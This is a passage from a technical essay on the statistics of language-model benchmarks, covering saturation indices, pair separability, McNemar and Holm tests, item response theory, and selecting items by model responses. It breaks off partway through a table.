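They chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full count would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation. But a larger test does have less sampling error, so that part of the effect is real. A better argument for a smaller effective size is that extra items don't remove other kinds of error, such as a prompt that happens to suit one model. That argument doesn't favor the square root in particular, though, and the square root is a severe penalty,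 because halving the standard error then takes 16 times as many items instead of four.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the exponent matters by recalculating the index for their 60 benchmarks with exponents of 0 and 1 instead of 0.5. The order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 respectively with the original order. But only 23 percent of benchmarks kept their category with exponent 0, and 18 percent with exponent 1, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. When the index used the top three models instead of the top five, 48 percent kept their category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

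The index also can't replace a significance test. On Humanity's Last Exam, 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth across 2,500 questions. Using the square root of the question count, 50, as the sample size gives an R of 1.23. That is below the usual significance cutoff of 1.96, yet the index is 0.22 and the benchmark counts as having low saturation. With all 2,500 questions counted, R would be about 8.7, well above the cutoff.

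A benchmark can also have a high index when models haven't mastered the task. LiveBench, a mixed test regularly updated with new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only around 79 percent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found the same pattern in writing. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, mostly with top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar's explanation is that writing quality depends partly on readers' tastes, which the prompt doesn't reveal.

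### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 to choose their benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. The leaderboard scores date from roughly late 2025, judging by the top-five lists, which include models such as GPT-5, Grok 4 and o3. Stronger models have come out since, so more of these benchmarks are probably saturated now.

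Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were in the very high category. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 42.9 percent of those released in the previous two years and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties. Citation counts added little once age was controlled for.

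Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly true by definition. The formula for the saturation index includes the number of items, so if two benchmarks have identical scores, the larger one always gets the lower index. Using more items is still good advice, because it makes real differences easier to detect.

Keeping test items private showed no clear benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Multiple-choice and free-form tests saturated about equally often. This comparison is more informative because the two groups contained 28 and 31 benchmarks.

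The synthetic benchmarks may have shown little saturation because of how they were selected, as well as because they were new. A model-written test on which every model immediately scored 98 percent would be unlikely to appear in five developers' reports, so it would probably be missing from the sample. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often directly prompted tests saturate.

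### Counting separated pairs

A more direct approach is to count the pairs of models that a benchmark can tell apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure called separability with confidence, which is the share of model pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. They devised it for Arena-Hard, 500 demanding requests that a language model picked from real conversations with chatbots. On 20 leading models from April 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4 percent of pairs, while MT-Bench, an older and smaller test, separated 22.6 percent.

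Li and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrapping, which works even for scores that have no simple standard-error formula. For the shop, a program would draw 400 reviews at random from the set of 400, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some reviews would appear several times and others not at all. It would calculate the model's score on this sample, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the scores. Li and colleagues used only 100 rounds, so the ends of their intervals are imprecise because only two or three results lie beyond each one.

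On set A, the standard-error formula gives intervals of 98.0 to 100.0 percent for the best model and 94.1 to 97.9 percent for the worst. These don't overlap, so the set separates one of the ten pairs of models. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate near 0 and 100 percent, gives 97.5 to 99.6 percent and 93.6 to 97.5 percent. These just overlap, so the set separates no pairs. On set B, both methods separate all ten pairs.

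Non-overlapping intervals are a stricter requirement than a significant difference. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant. Comparing intervals also ignores that the models answered the same items.

### Paired tests

When two models take the same benchmark, most items don't show which is better, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

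Suppose one model misses 8 of the 400 reviews and another misses 16, for scores of 98 and 96 percent. An unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 10 percent of the time. That is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the first model's 8 misses are all among the second model's 16, the models disagree on 8 reviews and the first model is right on all of them, which gives a p-value of 0.008. If they have no misses in common, they disagree on 24 reviews and the first model is right on 16 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.15. The same two scores can therefore be clear or weak evidence of a difference, and the engineer needs each model's result on every review to tell which.

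Pairing two models' scores by item usually makes a real difference easier to tell from noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives the general form of this method, building on Miller (2024). The method subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. This standard error is smaller than the unpaired one whenever the two models tend to score low on the same items.

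Results from *BOBA-Bench*, a test of coding agents, show the gain. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. On their first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.8 percent of chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 60.7 percent. Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as two separate samples, gives a p-value of 0.16. But Opus 5.5 completed 38 chains that Opus 5 failed, and Opus 5 completed 21 that Opus 5.5 failed. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of 0.036. Of the 45 possible pairs of agents, Fisher's test separated 20 and McNemar's test separated 26.

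Bootstrapping can also be paired. In each round, the program draws one sample of items, scores both models on it and records the gap between their scores. After thousands of rounds, the two models count as separated if the middle 95 percent of the gaps excludes zero.

### Repeated runs and related items

Models do not always answer the same item the same way, so a score depends on luck in the answers as well as in the choice of items. Running every item several times and averaging the results reduces the luck in the answers. In the *BOBA-Bench* results, GLM-5.3 ranked seventh on first attempts, with 46.4 percent of chains completed, but fifth over eight attempts per chain, with 51.2 percent.

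Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. If the engineer runs 400 reviews eight times each, there are 3,200 results but still only 400 reviews, so a standard error calculated with n = 3,200 would be too small. The simplest remedy is to average the eight results for each review and treat the averages as 400 observations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this in its bootstrap by resampling whole questions, each with all its repeated answers.

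The same problem arises when items resemble each other, for example when several questions concern one passage or when the engineer puts one false claim into four reviews. Statisticians call such groups clusters. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the one that ignored clusters, and the gap was largest when the clusters were large and their items very similar. These mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small.

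### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests, and each test at the 5 percent level adds a chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19 percent of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of pairs, so with ten pairs a p-value must be below 0.005. In the simulation this reduced false alarms to 4 percent. Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05 / 10, the next smallest with 0.05 / 9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

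Mandujano Reyes also compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where their scores ran from 23.8 to 29.1 percent. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly whether or not the tests were paired, even though pairing cut the standard error of a gap by about a fifth. Only three of the five remained significant after either correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons could determine whether set A separates any models. If the best model's 4 misses are all among the worst model's 16, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0005, which is below Holm's first threshold. If the two models share no misses, the p-value rises to 0.012, which is too high to pass.

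The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every pair of models compared, including pairs that looked uninteresting once the scores were in. This holds even if an engineer tests only the largest gap, because they used the scores to choose it.

### What the counts show on published benchmarks

Cuadron and Gupta applied Fisher's test to the published results of two other benchmarks that give coding agents a series of requests. Their own benchmark appears twice in the table, once with Fisher's test and once with McNemar's. Adjacent pairs are models ranked next to each other.

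| Benchmark | All pairs separated | Adjacent pairs | Pairs in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 9 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| SlopCodeBench, strict scoring | 27 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| BOBA-Bench, Fisher | 20 of 45 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| BOBA-Bench, McNemar | 26 of 45 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

None of these counts is corrected for multiple comparisons. After Holm's correction, 17 of *BOBA-Bench*'s 26 separated pairs remain, and Opus 5.5 no longer has a significant lead over Opus 5.

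A benchmark with too few tasks can fail to separate the leading models even without a ceiling effect. This happens with SWE-Milestone, which has 98 tasks, and SlopCodeBench, which has 196. The best agent resolved only 13.4 percent of the tasks on SWE-Milestone and 14.8 percent on SlopCodeBench. Cuadron and Gupta could not test a third benchmark, SWE-Chain, because it reports averages over 12 chains from a single run with no measure of their variation.

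This audit is weaker evidence than the table suggests. In another appendix, Cuadron and Gupta write that the calculations need revision before they can support claims about significance, and they withdraw a blanket claim that the other benchmarks don't separate models. One reason is that they had to estimate the number of solved tasks in SWE-Milestone from its published rate, which is an average of averages. Its tasks also come from only seven projects, so they are not independent. Accounting for this dependence would probably leave even fewer pairs separated, but paired tests on the unpublished individual results might separate more.

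*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents using their individual results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It uses the leaderboard as it stood on July 30, 2026, with agents submitted between 2023 and 2025. The top 30 entries spanned 8.8 points, and McNemar's test found no significant difference within any of the 29 adjacent pairs. Adjacent entries typically differed by one in the number of problems solved, but there were 61 problems that only one of the two solved. With 61 such problems, a difference is significant only if they split at least 39 to 22, which is a gap of 3.4 points.

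Adjacent pairs are the hardest to separate, so counting all 435 pairs among the top 30 entries makes the same benchmark look better. McNemar's test separated 194 of these pairs, or 41 after Holm's correction. On a larger version with 2,294 problems, the test separated 14 of 23 adjacent pairs. Scores on that version also varied much more, from 0.2 to 52.6 percent, so the extra problems don't fully explain the result.

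Liu and colleagues also found five cases in which developers had submitted the same agent software with the same model on different dates. Results in each case differed by 13 to 116 solved problems, with a median of 27, or 5.4 points. The software may have changed between submissions, so these differences may not be purely chance, but the median is large compared with the 8.8 points that separate first place from 30th.

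*PRISM-VLM*, the test for compact models that process images and text, did much better on this measure. In a paired bootstrap over its 6,238 items, it separated 97.0 percent of the 861 pairs among 42 models. The 15 older benchmarks from which it took its items each separated between 44 and 80 percent. A Bonferroni correction lowered *PRISM-VLM*'s figure only to 94.5 percent.

Part of that advantage comes from having more items. Mantis, an older benchmark with 205 items, separated 44.0 percent of pairs. *PRISM-VLM* separated 81.4 percent when cut to the same number of items, so its size and its scoring method both contributed. The panel also helped, because it ranged from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Flash, and many of those pairs would be easy to separate on almost any test.

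### A reporting procedure

For the shop, all this comes down to a few steps.

1. Run every model on the same reviews, several times each, with the settings the shop will actually use. Save the result for every review, and record the model versions and the date.
2. Report each model's detection rate and false-alarm rate with the number of reviews and a 95 percent interval. Use Wilson's interval or a bootstrap near the ceiling, and keep repeated runs and related reviews together when calculating it.
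3. Compare every pair with a paired test and apply Holm's correction across all of them.
4. Report how many pairs the set separates overall, among neighbours in the ranking and among the strongest models, next to a plain measure of spread such as the mean pairwise difference. Anyone who also gives a saturation index should state the exponent.
5. For pairs that the set doesn't separate, give the interval for the gap instead of calling the models equal. For the models at 98 and 96 percent, the unpaired interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, and a 4-point difference might matter to the shop.
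6. To compare two test sets, use the same models and the same number of reviews, drawing random subsets from the larger set if necessary.

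## Which items do the separating?

On set A, the five models scored between 96 and 99 percent on 400 reviews and made 48 mistakes in total. The mistakes involved at most 48 different reviews, so all five models were right about at least 352. Those reviews raised every score equally and didn't help rank the models.

### Counting pairs

An item separates two models if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If k of m models get an item right, m − k get it wrong, so the item separates k × (m − k) pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs. An item separates none of them if all twelve are right, 11 if eleven are right, and 36 if six are right.

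*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) applied this count to IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions that an expert wrote about Indian financial regulations. The twelve models tested ranged from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Models that were right | Items | Pairs each item separates | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 | 13% |
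| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 | 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 | 69% |

More than a third of the items did not separate any models, because all twelve models got 143 items right and all twelve got 5 wrong. The 134 items in the last row are a third of the test but accounted for 68.9 percent of the separations. Each nearly unanimous item still separated one model from the other eleven.

The share of unanimous items depends partly on how many models are in the panel. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. They had to drop at most 188 of 5,255 items (3.6 percent) for being unanimous, because with that many models, at least one usually disagrees with the rest. A fairer way to compare panels of different sizes is the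 average share of model pairs that an item separates, which was 22.9 percent on IndiaFinBench.

IndiaFinBench includes a task in which a model must say whether two passages of regulation contradict each other. Most of the models caught all nine real contradictions. The models differed mainly in how often they wrongly reported a contradiction in the 53 consistent pairs.

The expert's difficulty labels didn't identify which items separated the models. Pall had labelled questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

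Some of the separations came from the scoring. Pall's program compared each answer with the wording of a reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that said "50%" where the reference said "fifty per cent". When another language model judged the answers, the number marked wrong fell from about 970 to about 390, and the new ranking of the models was nothing like the original. Each of the 134 items in the last row had at least three wrong answers, which makes at least 402 in total, so there must be fewer such items under the judge's verdicts. The judge also made mistakes. On 174 answers where it disagreed with a second judge, Pall agreed with the first judge only 43 percent of the time.

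### Item response theory

The pair count doesn't depend on which models were right. An item that only the weakest of twelve models gets right separates 11 pairs, the same as an item that only the strongest gets right. Lucky guesses also separate pairs. If all twelve models each answered an item by tossing a coin, it would separate 33 pairs on average, more than twice the IndiaFinBench average.

Item response theory addresses this by estimating the models' abilities together with the properties of the items. The logistic curve used earlier to show how easy items squeeze scores together had only an ability and a difficulty. The fullest common version gives a model's chance of success as

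c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and the other four letters describe the item.

- The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is steepest.
- The discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is there.
- The guessing rate, c, is the chance of success for a model with very little ability.
- The upper limit, u, is the chance for a model with unlimited ability. It can be below 100 percent if the item is ambiguous or has a faulty answer key.

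In the earlier example, models with abilities of 2 and 3 caught a subtle false claim 38 and 62 percent of the time. That assumed a discrimination of 1, no guessing and an upper limit of 100 percent. With a discrimination of 2, they would catch it 27 and 73 percent of the time. With 0.2, they would catch it 48 and 52 percent of the time, and the item would be of little use for telling which model is better. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), such a flat curve means that even some strong models failed the item.

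A program fits the curves by searching for the abilities and item properties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between abilities and difficulties matter.

### Why half right is best

An item tells us more about a model's ability if the chance of success, P, rises steeply with ability, and less if luck has a large effect on the answer. Without guessing or an upper limit, the slope of the curve is a × P(1 − P) and the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P). Statisticians define the item's information as the squared slope divided by the variance, which comes to

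a² × P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is 50 percent. The pair count has the same shape, because k × (m − k) equals m² times the share of models that were right times the share that were wrong.

An item with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.25 units of information about the ability of a model that succeeds on it half the time, and about 0.02 units if the model succeeds 98 percent of the time. It therefore takes about 13 of the easier items to provide as much information as one of the harder ones. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 400 reviews, it would be 0.10 at a 50 percent success rate and 0.36 at 98 percent.

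When models can guess, a question is most informative at a higher success rate, because a right answer may be luck. On a question with four options and a guessing rate of 25 percent, information peaks when the model succeeds 68 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question with a guessing rate of 50 percent, it peaks at 81 percent, and the peak is only about a third as high as it would be without guessing. So if a benchmark asks models whether a review contains a false claim, a score of 80 percent doesn't necessarily mean the reviews are too easy.

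High discrimination helps only if an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. When they match, an item with a discrimination of 3 gives nine times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. If both items are 2 units too easy for the model, the item with the higher discrimination gives only about a fifth as much information as the other, because the model almost never fails it.

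### Items that stronger models miss

Sometimes the curve slopes downwards, meaning stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones. This is called negative discrimination, and it is often a sign of a wrong answer key. If the generator records a true claim as false, strong models lose the point for not flagging it, while a weak model that flags nearly everything gets the point.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern in the answers of 114 models to find faulty keys in seven benchmarks. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of matching the key rises to 100 percent with ability and one in which it falls to zero. The falling curve fitted better for 874 of about 19,000 items. For one of these, the keyed answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

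Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. However, the wrong-key labels came from GPT-5.4, which combined the outputs of several strong models. The method flags items where strong models' answers differ from the key, so the check partly relies on the same evidence.

Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler signal, which did nearly as well. They correlated models' success on each item with their average scores on the rest of the item's group. Of the 200 items with the lowest correlations, 88 percent had wrong keys by the same standard. Planting errors in answers caused some of the wrong keys, because the intended winner was sometimes so terse that a detailed answer with a planted flaw could still be better.

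### What the fitted curves show

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated all four item properties for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using eight models that were strong at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four weak ones. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Nearly all the items were therefore too easy for the best models, with difficulties at least 2 units below those models' abilities, and today's models are stronger.

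The table shows how four of the benchmarks rank among all 11 on average item properties, where 1 is the highest. GPQA Diamond contains science questions written by experts, TheoremQA contains questions that require a theorem, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| TheoremQA | 1 | 10 | 2 |
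| MATH | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 2 | 11 |

The two benchmarks with the most discriminating items gave the least information. These items have steep curves that separate weak models from strong ones, but the strong models are already on the flat part at the top. When Zhou and colleagues scored the stronger models on only the 1,000 most discriminating items, the scores had almost no variance.

Fitted abilities can make a saturated safety benchmark still appear to separate models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) fitted item difficulty and discrimination on six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95 percent of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

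Most of that range comes from the change of scale. The logistic curve stretches differences near 100 percent, much as comparing error counts does. On this 1,000-item benchmark, a score of 99.9 percent means one unsafe answer and 95.7 percent means 43, which is a real difference. But one unsafe answer and three are also about 1.1 units apart on a curve with a discrimination of 1, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

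The fits are more useful for showing how unevenly items contribute. Spagliardi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the items' discrimination by its mean. The result ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafety, where items contribute fairly evenly, to 0.97 on a biology test, where a few items account for much of the separation between models.

### The spread of difficulty

A benchmark score weights every item equally, so the most common difficulty level counts the most. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties. They rescale the difficulties to run from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest, then measure two properties of the distribution.

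Mismatch is the average distance items would have to move to match a chosen distribution, by default an even one. Suppose four reviews have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Evenly spread reviews would be at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the mismatch is 0.24. The other measure is the largest gap between neighbouring items, which is 0.8 in this example.

Of 25 benchmarks, 10 had a mismatch of at least 0.10 and 8 had a gap of at least 0.10. Sun and colleagues proved that a benchmark can distort the difference between two models by at most the mismatch times the fastest rate at which that difference changes with difficulty. If that rate is at most 50 points over the whole difficulty range, the mismatch of 0.164 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, can shift the difference by up to 8 points. A model that leads by more than that under the chosen distribution will also lead on the benchmark,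 apart from sampling noise.

They also proved that if a model improves only within a gap in difficulty, the benchmark may not detect it, no matter how often anyone repeats the test. HumanEval has a gap of 0.165, about a sixth of its difficulty range. The proof describes a worst case, though, which doesn't fit the curves that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. On those curves, greater ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty, so some improvement would show up outside the gap.

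Neither measure can show that a whole test is too easy. Because of the rescaling, a set of crude false claims can have a perfectly even distribution when every strong model catches all of them. An even distribution also isn't always the right target. A shop choosing among five strong models wants many reviews whose difficulty is close to those models' abilities and few that only a weak model would miss.

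### Too few models, and more than one ability

Exams have thousands of test-takers, while a panel may have a dozen models. Asking each model the same question many times gives a more precise estimate of its success rate, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't add independent test-takers. Zhou and colleagues estimated four properties per item from only 12 right-or-wrong answers. When they refitted the curves to random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 or higher. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the correlations don't show that another panel would give similar results.

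In the more demanding test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, estimated each item's discrimination separately in each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept on average only 28 percent of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests. An item that happens to divide a small panel of models perfectly gets an enormous discrimination estimate, because a steeper curve always fits it better. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised the figures to 68 and 76 percent.

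Difficulty is easier to estimate. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks and refitted the curves with each model left out in turn. The new difficulty estimates correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher, although the fits share most of their models.

They also found that curves with equal discrimination were the better choice on 21 of 25 benchmarks, after a penalty for extra complexity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. The two studies used different benchmarks and different numbers of models, and the dozen models in the first may be too few to show that items differ in discrimination.

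The assumption of a single ability is also doubtful. Across the eight safety benchmarks, a model with one underlying factor fitted poorly and explained 47 percent of the variance in the models' abilities. Three factors explained 77 percent. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful.

Detection tasks may have the same problem. If the models on a panel differ mainly in how readily they flag reviews as flawed, fitting flawed and sound reviews together could give the sound ones negative discrimination even though their answer keys are correct.

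Five models are too few for the shop's engineer to estimate discrimination reliably. The engineer can still count how many pairs of models each review separates, with separate tallies for flawed and sound reviews, and read every review that the weaker models got right and the stronger ones got wrong.

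## Can items be picked by how models answer them?

The shop's engineer could have the generator write 2,000 reviews instead of 400, run a panel of models on all of them, and keep the ones that separate the models. The test results show which reviews are hard, so the generator doesn't have to predict it. Researchers have used such results both to guide what a generator writes next and to choose among items already written. In both cases, some of the extra spread in the models' scores may be an artifact of the selection.

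### Searching for a topic

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated benchmark writing as a search for a good topic. They scored each topic on three measures:

- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. It is 0.01 for set A and 0.09 for set B.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean. It is 0.009 for set A and 0.152 for set B.
- Novelty is high when the topic ranks models in an order that older benchmarks don't predict.

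The total is novelty plus difficulty plus ten times separability. Separability is multiplied by ten because its values are much smaller than the other two. A topic must also be important, which for factual subjects means its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

The search runs as follows.

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics within a subject such as history.
2. For each topic, it receives relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions that the articles answer.
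3. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers the questions without the articles.
4. GPT-4 Turbo sees the accuracy on each topic and proposes five more topics that should produce lower scores. It repeats this for eight rounds.
5. The program scores every topic on all three measures, using 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo then writes 300 to 500 questions on the winner.

The loop selects only for difficulty. Separability is considered only at the last step, because measuring it requires running all 17 models. The table compares the separability of the resulting questions with that of human-written tests, in percentage points.

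| Subject | Human-written | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Economics | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Science | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Multilingual | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Mathematics | 17.8 | 12.2 |

Li and colleagues report an average gain in separability of about 1 point and say that it improved in every subject. But in their figures, separability falls in mathematics, and the 1-point average fits only the other four subjects. None of those four gains is larger than the noise, which they estimate as a standard deviation of 1.6 points for sets of this size. Difficulty increased more clearly, with the best model's error rate in economics rising from 5.6 to 32.1 percent.

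The articles contributed more to separability than the search did. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without the articles, two models answered every question correctly, the median score was 95 percent, and separability fell from 2.6 to 0.4 points. When it kept the articles but was no longer given earlier results, separability fell only to 2.1. Li and colleagues also mention LM-Examiner, an older test whose questions a model wrote from memory. ChatGPT scored above 97 percent on it and about 60 percent on AutoBencher's questions. So a model that writes questions without source material seems prone to producing a saturated benchmark even when it gets feedback, though the economics comparison covers only one subject.

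### Selecting single items

AutoBencher gives every question on a topic the same score, but *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) selects items one by one. It covers safety (refusing harmful requests), hallucination (inventing things when answering factual questions), over-refusal (wrongly refusing harmless requests) and privacy (withholding personal data). It uses three separate panels.

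1. The generator writes candidates from an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a database of AI incidents. Automatic checks discard those that are off topic, wrongly labelled or poorly written.
2. A steering panel of three small models answers each batch. If they do too well, the program tells the generator to make the next batch harder, and if they do too badly, easier.
3. An evaluation panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, answers all the candidates.
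4. The program builds the final set one item at a time, choosing the candidate with the highest weighted score on four objectives.
5. A testing panel, which includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3, takes the finished test.

Privacy items come from fixed templates and skip the steering step.

The four objectives are difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty. Difficulty is the share of the evaluation panel that fails an item. Diversity measures how much an item differs from those already chosen, and novelty measures how much it differs from the items in an older benchmark. In AutoBencher, novelty instead concerned the ranking of models.

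Separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer an item correctly, and it has the largest weight, 5. If half the models answer correctly, separability adds 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points to the item's score. It adds 0.45 points if 90 percent do and nothing if all of them do.

The table compares the range of scores on the older, static benchmark with the range on the generated one, in points.

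| | Static range | Generated range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14.1 | 47.7 |
| Hallucination | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Over-refusal | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Privacy | 42.7 | 47.3 |

Only safety changed a lot, and easy items may not fully explain why the models' static safety scores were so close. The static safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two check its output for harmful language. Models that refused the most tended to do worse on those two, so averaging all nine brought the models' scores closer together.

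The generated range of 47.7 points is also uncertain. A second judging model, LlamaGuard 4, rated 20 models between 75 and 100 percent safe. The paper also gives two safety scores for Gemma 3 27B, 85.5 percent in one table and 13.5 percent in another, apparently from the same judge.

The hallucination range depends heavily on one tiny model, Gemma 3 1B, which scored 46.4 percent. The other 13 models in the main comparison scored between 85.6 and 92.9 percent.

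Deniz and colleagues compared their final sets with random subsets of the same candidates to measure the effect of selection. The figures are the percentage of model pairs on the testing panel that scored more than 1 point apart.

| How the items were chosen | Hallucination | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| By difficulty alone | 85.9 | 93.2 |
| By the full set of objectives | 85.9 | 94.2 |

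The unselected items already produced most of the separation between models. Choosing items by difficulty alone achieved nearly all of the remaining gain, so weighting separability heavily made little difference.

### Keeping the hardest or most divisive items

The simplest rule is to keep the items that models get wrong most often. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) had models write and check 200 multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. Schmidt kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy across the study's 50 models.

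GPT-5 mini and the reasoning versions of Claude Opus 4.6, o3 and o4-mini still tied at 98 percent on those 100 questions, though o3 had also checked the questions while they were being written. The average included weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so a question that half the models missed could count as hard even if every strong model got it right.

A separate set of 100 questions left more room for improvement, with a best score of 87 percent. All were calculations that models had to answer in their own words. Schmidt chose them by type instead of by how models had answered.

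Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, selected requests that models disagreed on. Their aim was to find contradictions and gaps, rather than to rank models, in model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. Three models wrote the requests, which force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half.

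This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 differed enough from one another to be useful. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them. Claude 4 Opus rated how strongly each response favoured each of the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6. A scenario's disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for the value on which the models differed more.

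The researchers kept scenarios with a score of at least 1.5. A scenario with six ratings of 2 and six of 5 would just qualify. If eleven models gave the same rating, the scenario would qualify only if that rating was at one end of the scale and the twelfth model's was at the other. After the researchers removed similar scenarios, 43,960 remained.

They then checked whether disagreement pointed to problems in OpenAI's published specification. They compared 1,000 random scenarios with 1,000 on which five OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five) judged by majority vote whether each response followed the specification. At least one of the five models failed on 23.9 percent of the random scenarios and 82.1 percent of the high-disagreement ones. Some of that increase is expected, because the more responses vary, the more likely one of them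 is to break a rule.

The share of items that all five models failed rose from 1.1 to 5.1 percent. This is better evidence, since varied responses should make a unanimous failure less likely. The judges agreed with one another only about 70 percent of the time, so the exact rates are rough.

### Spread that comes from the selection

Suppose two equally good models each have a 70 percent chance of judging any review correctly, independently of each other. On 400 reviews, the expected results are:

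| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
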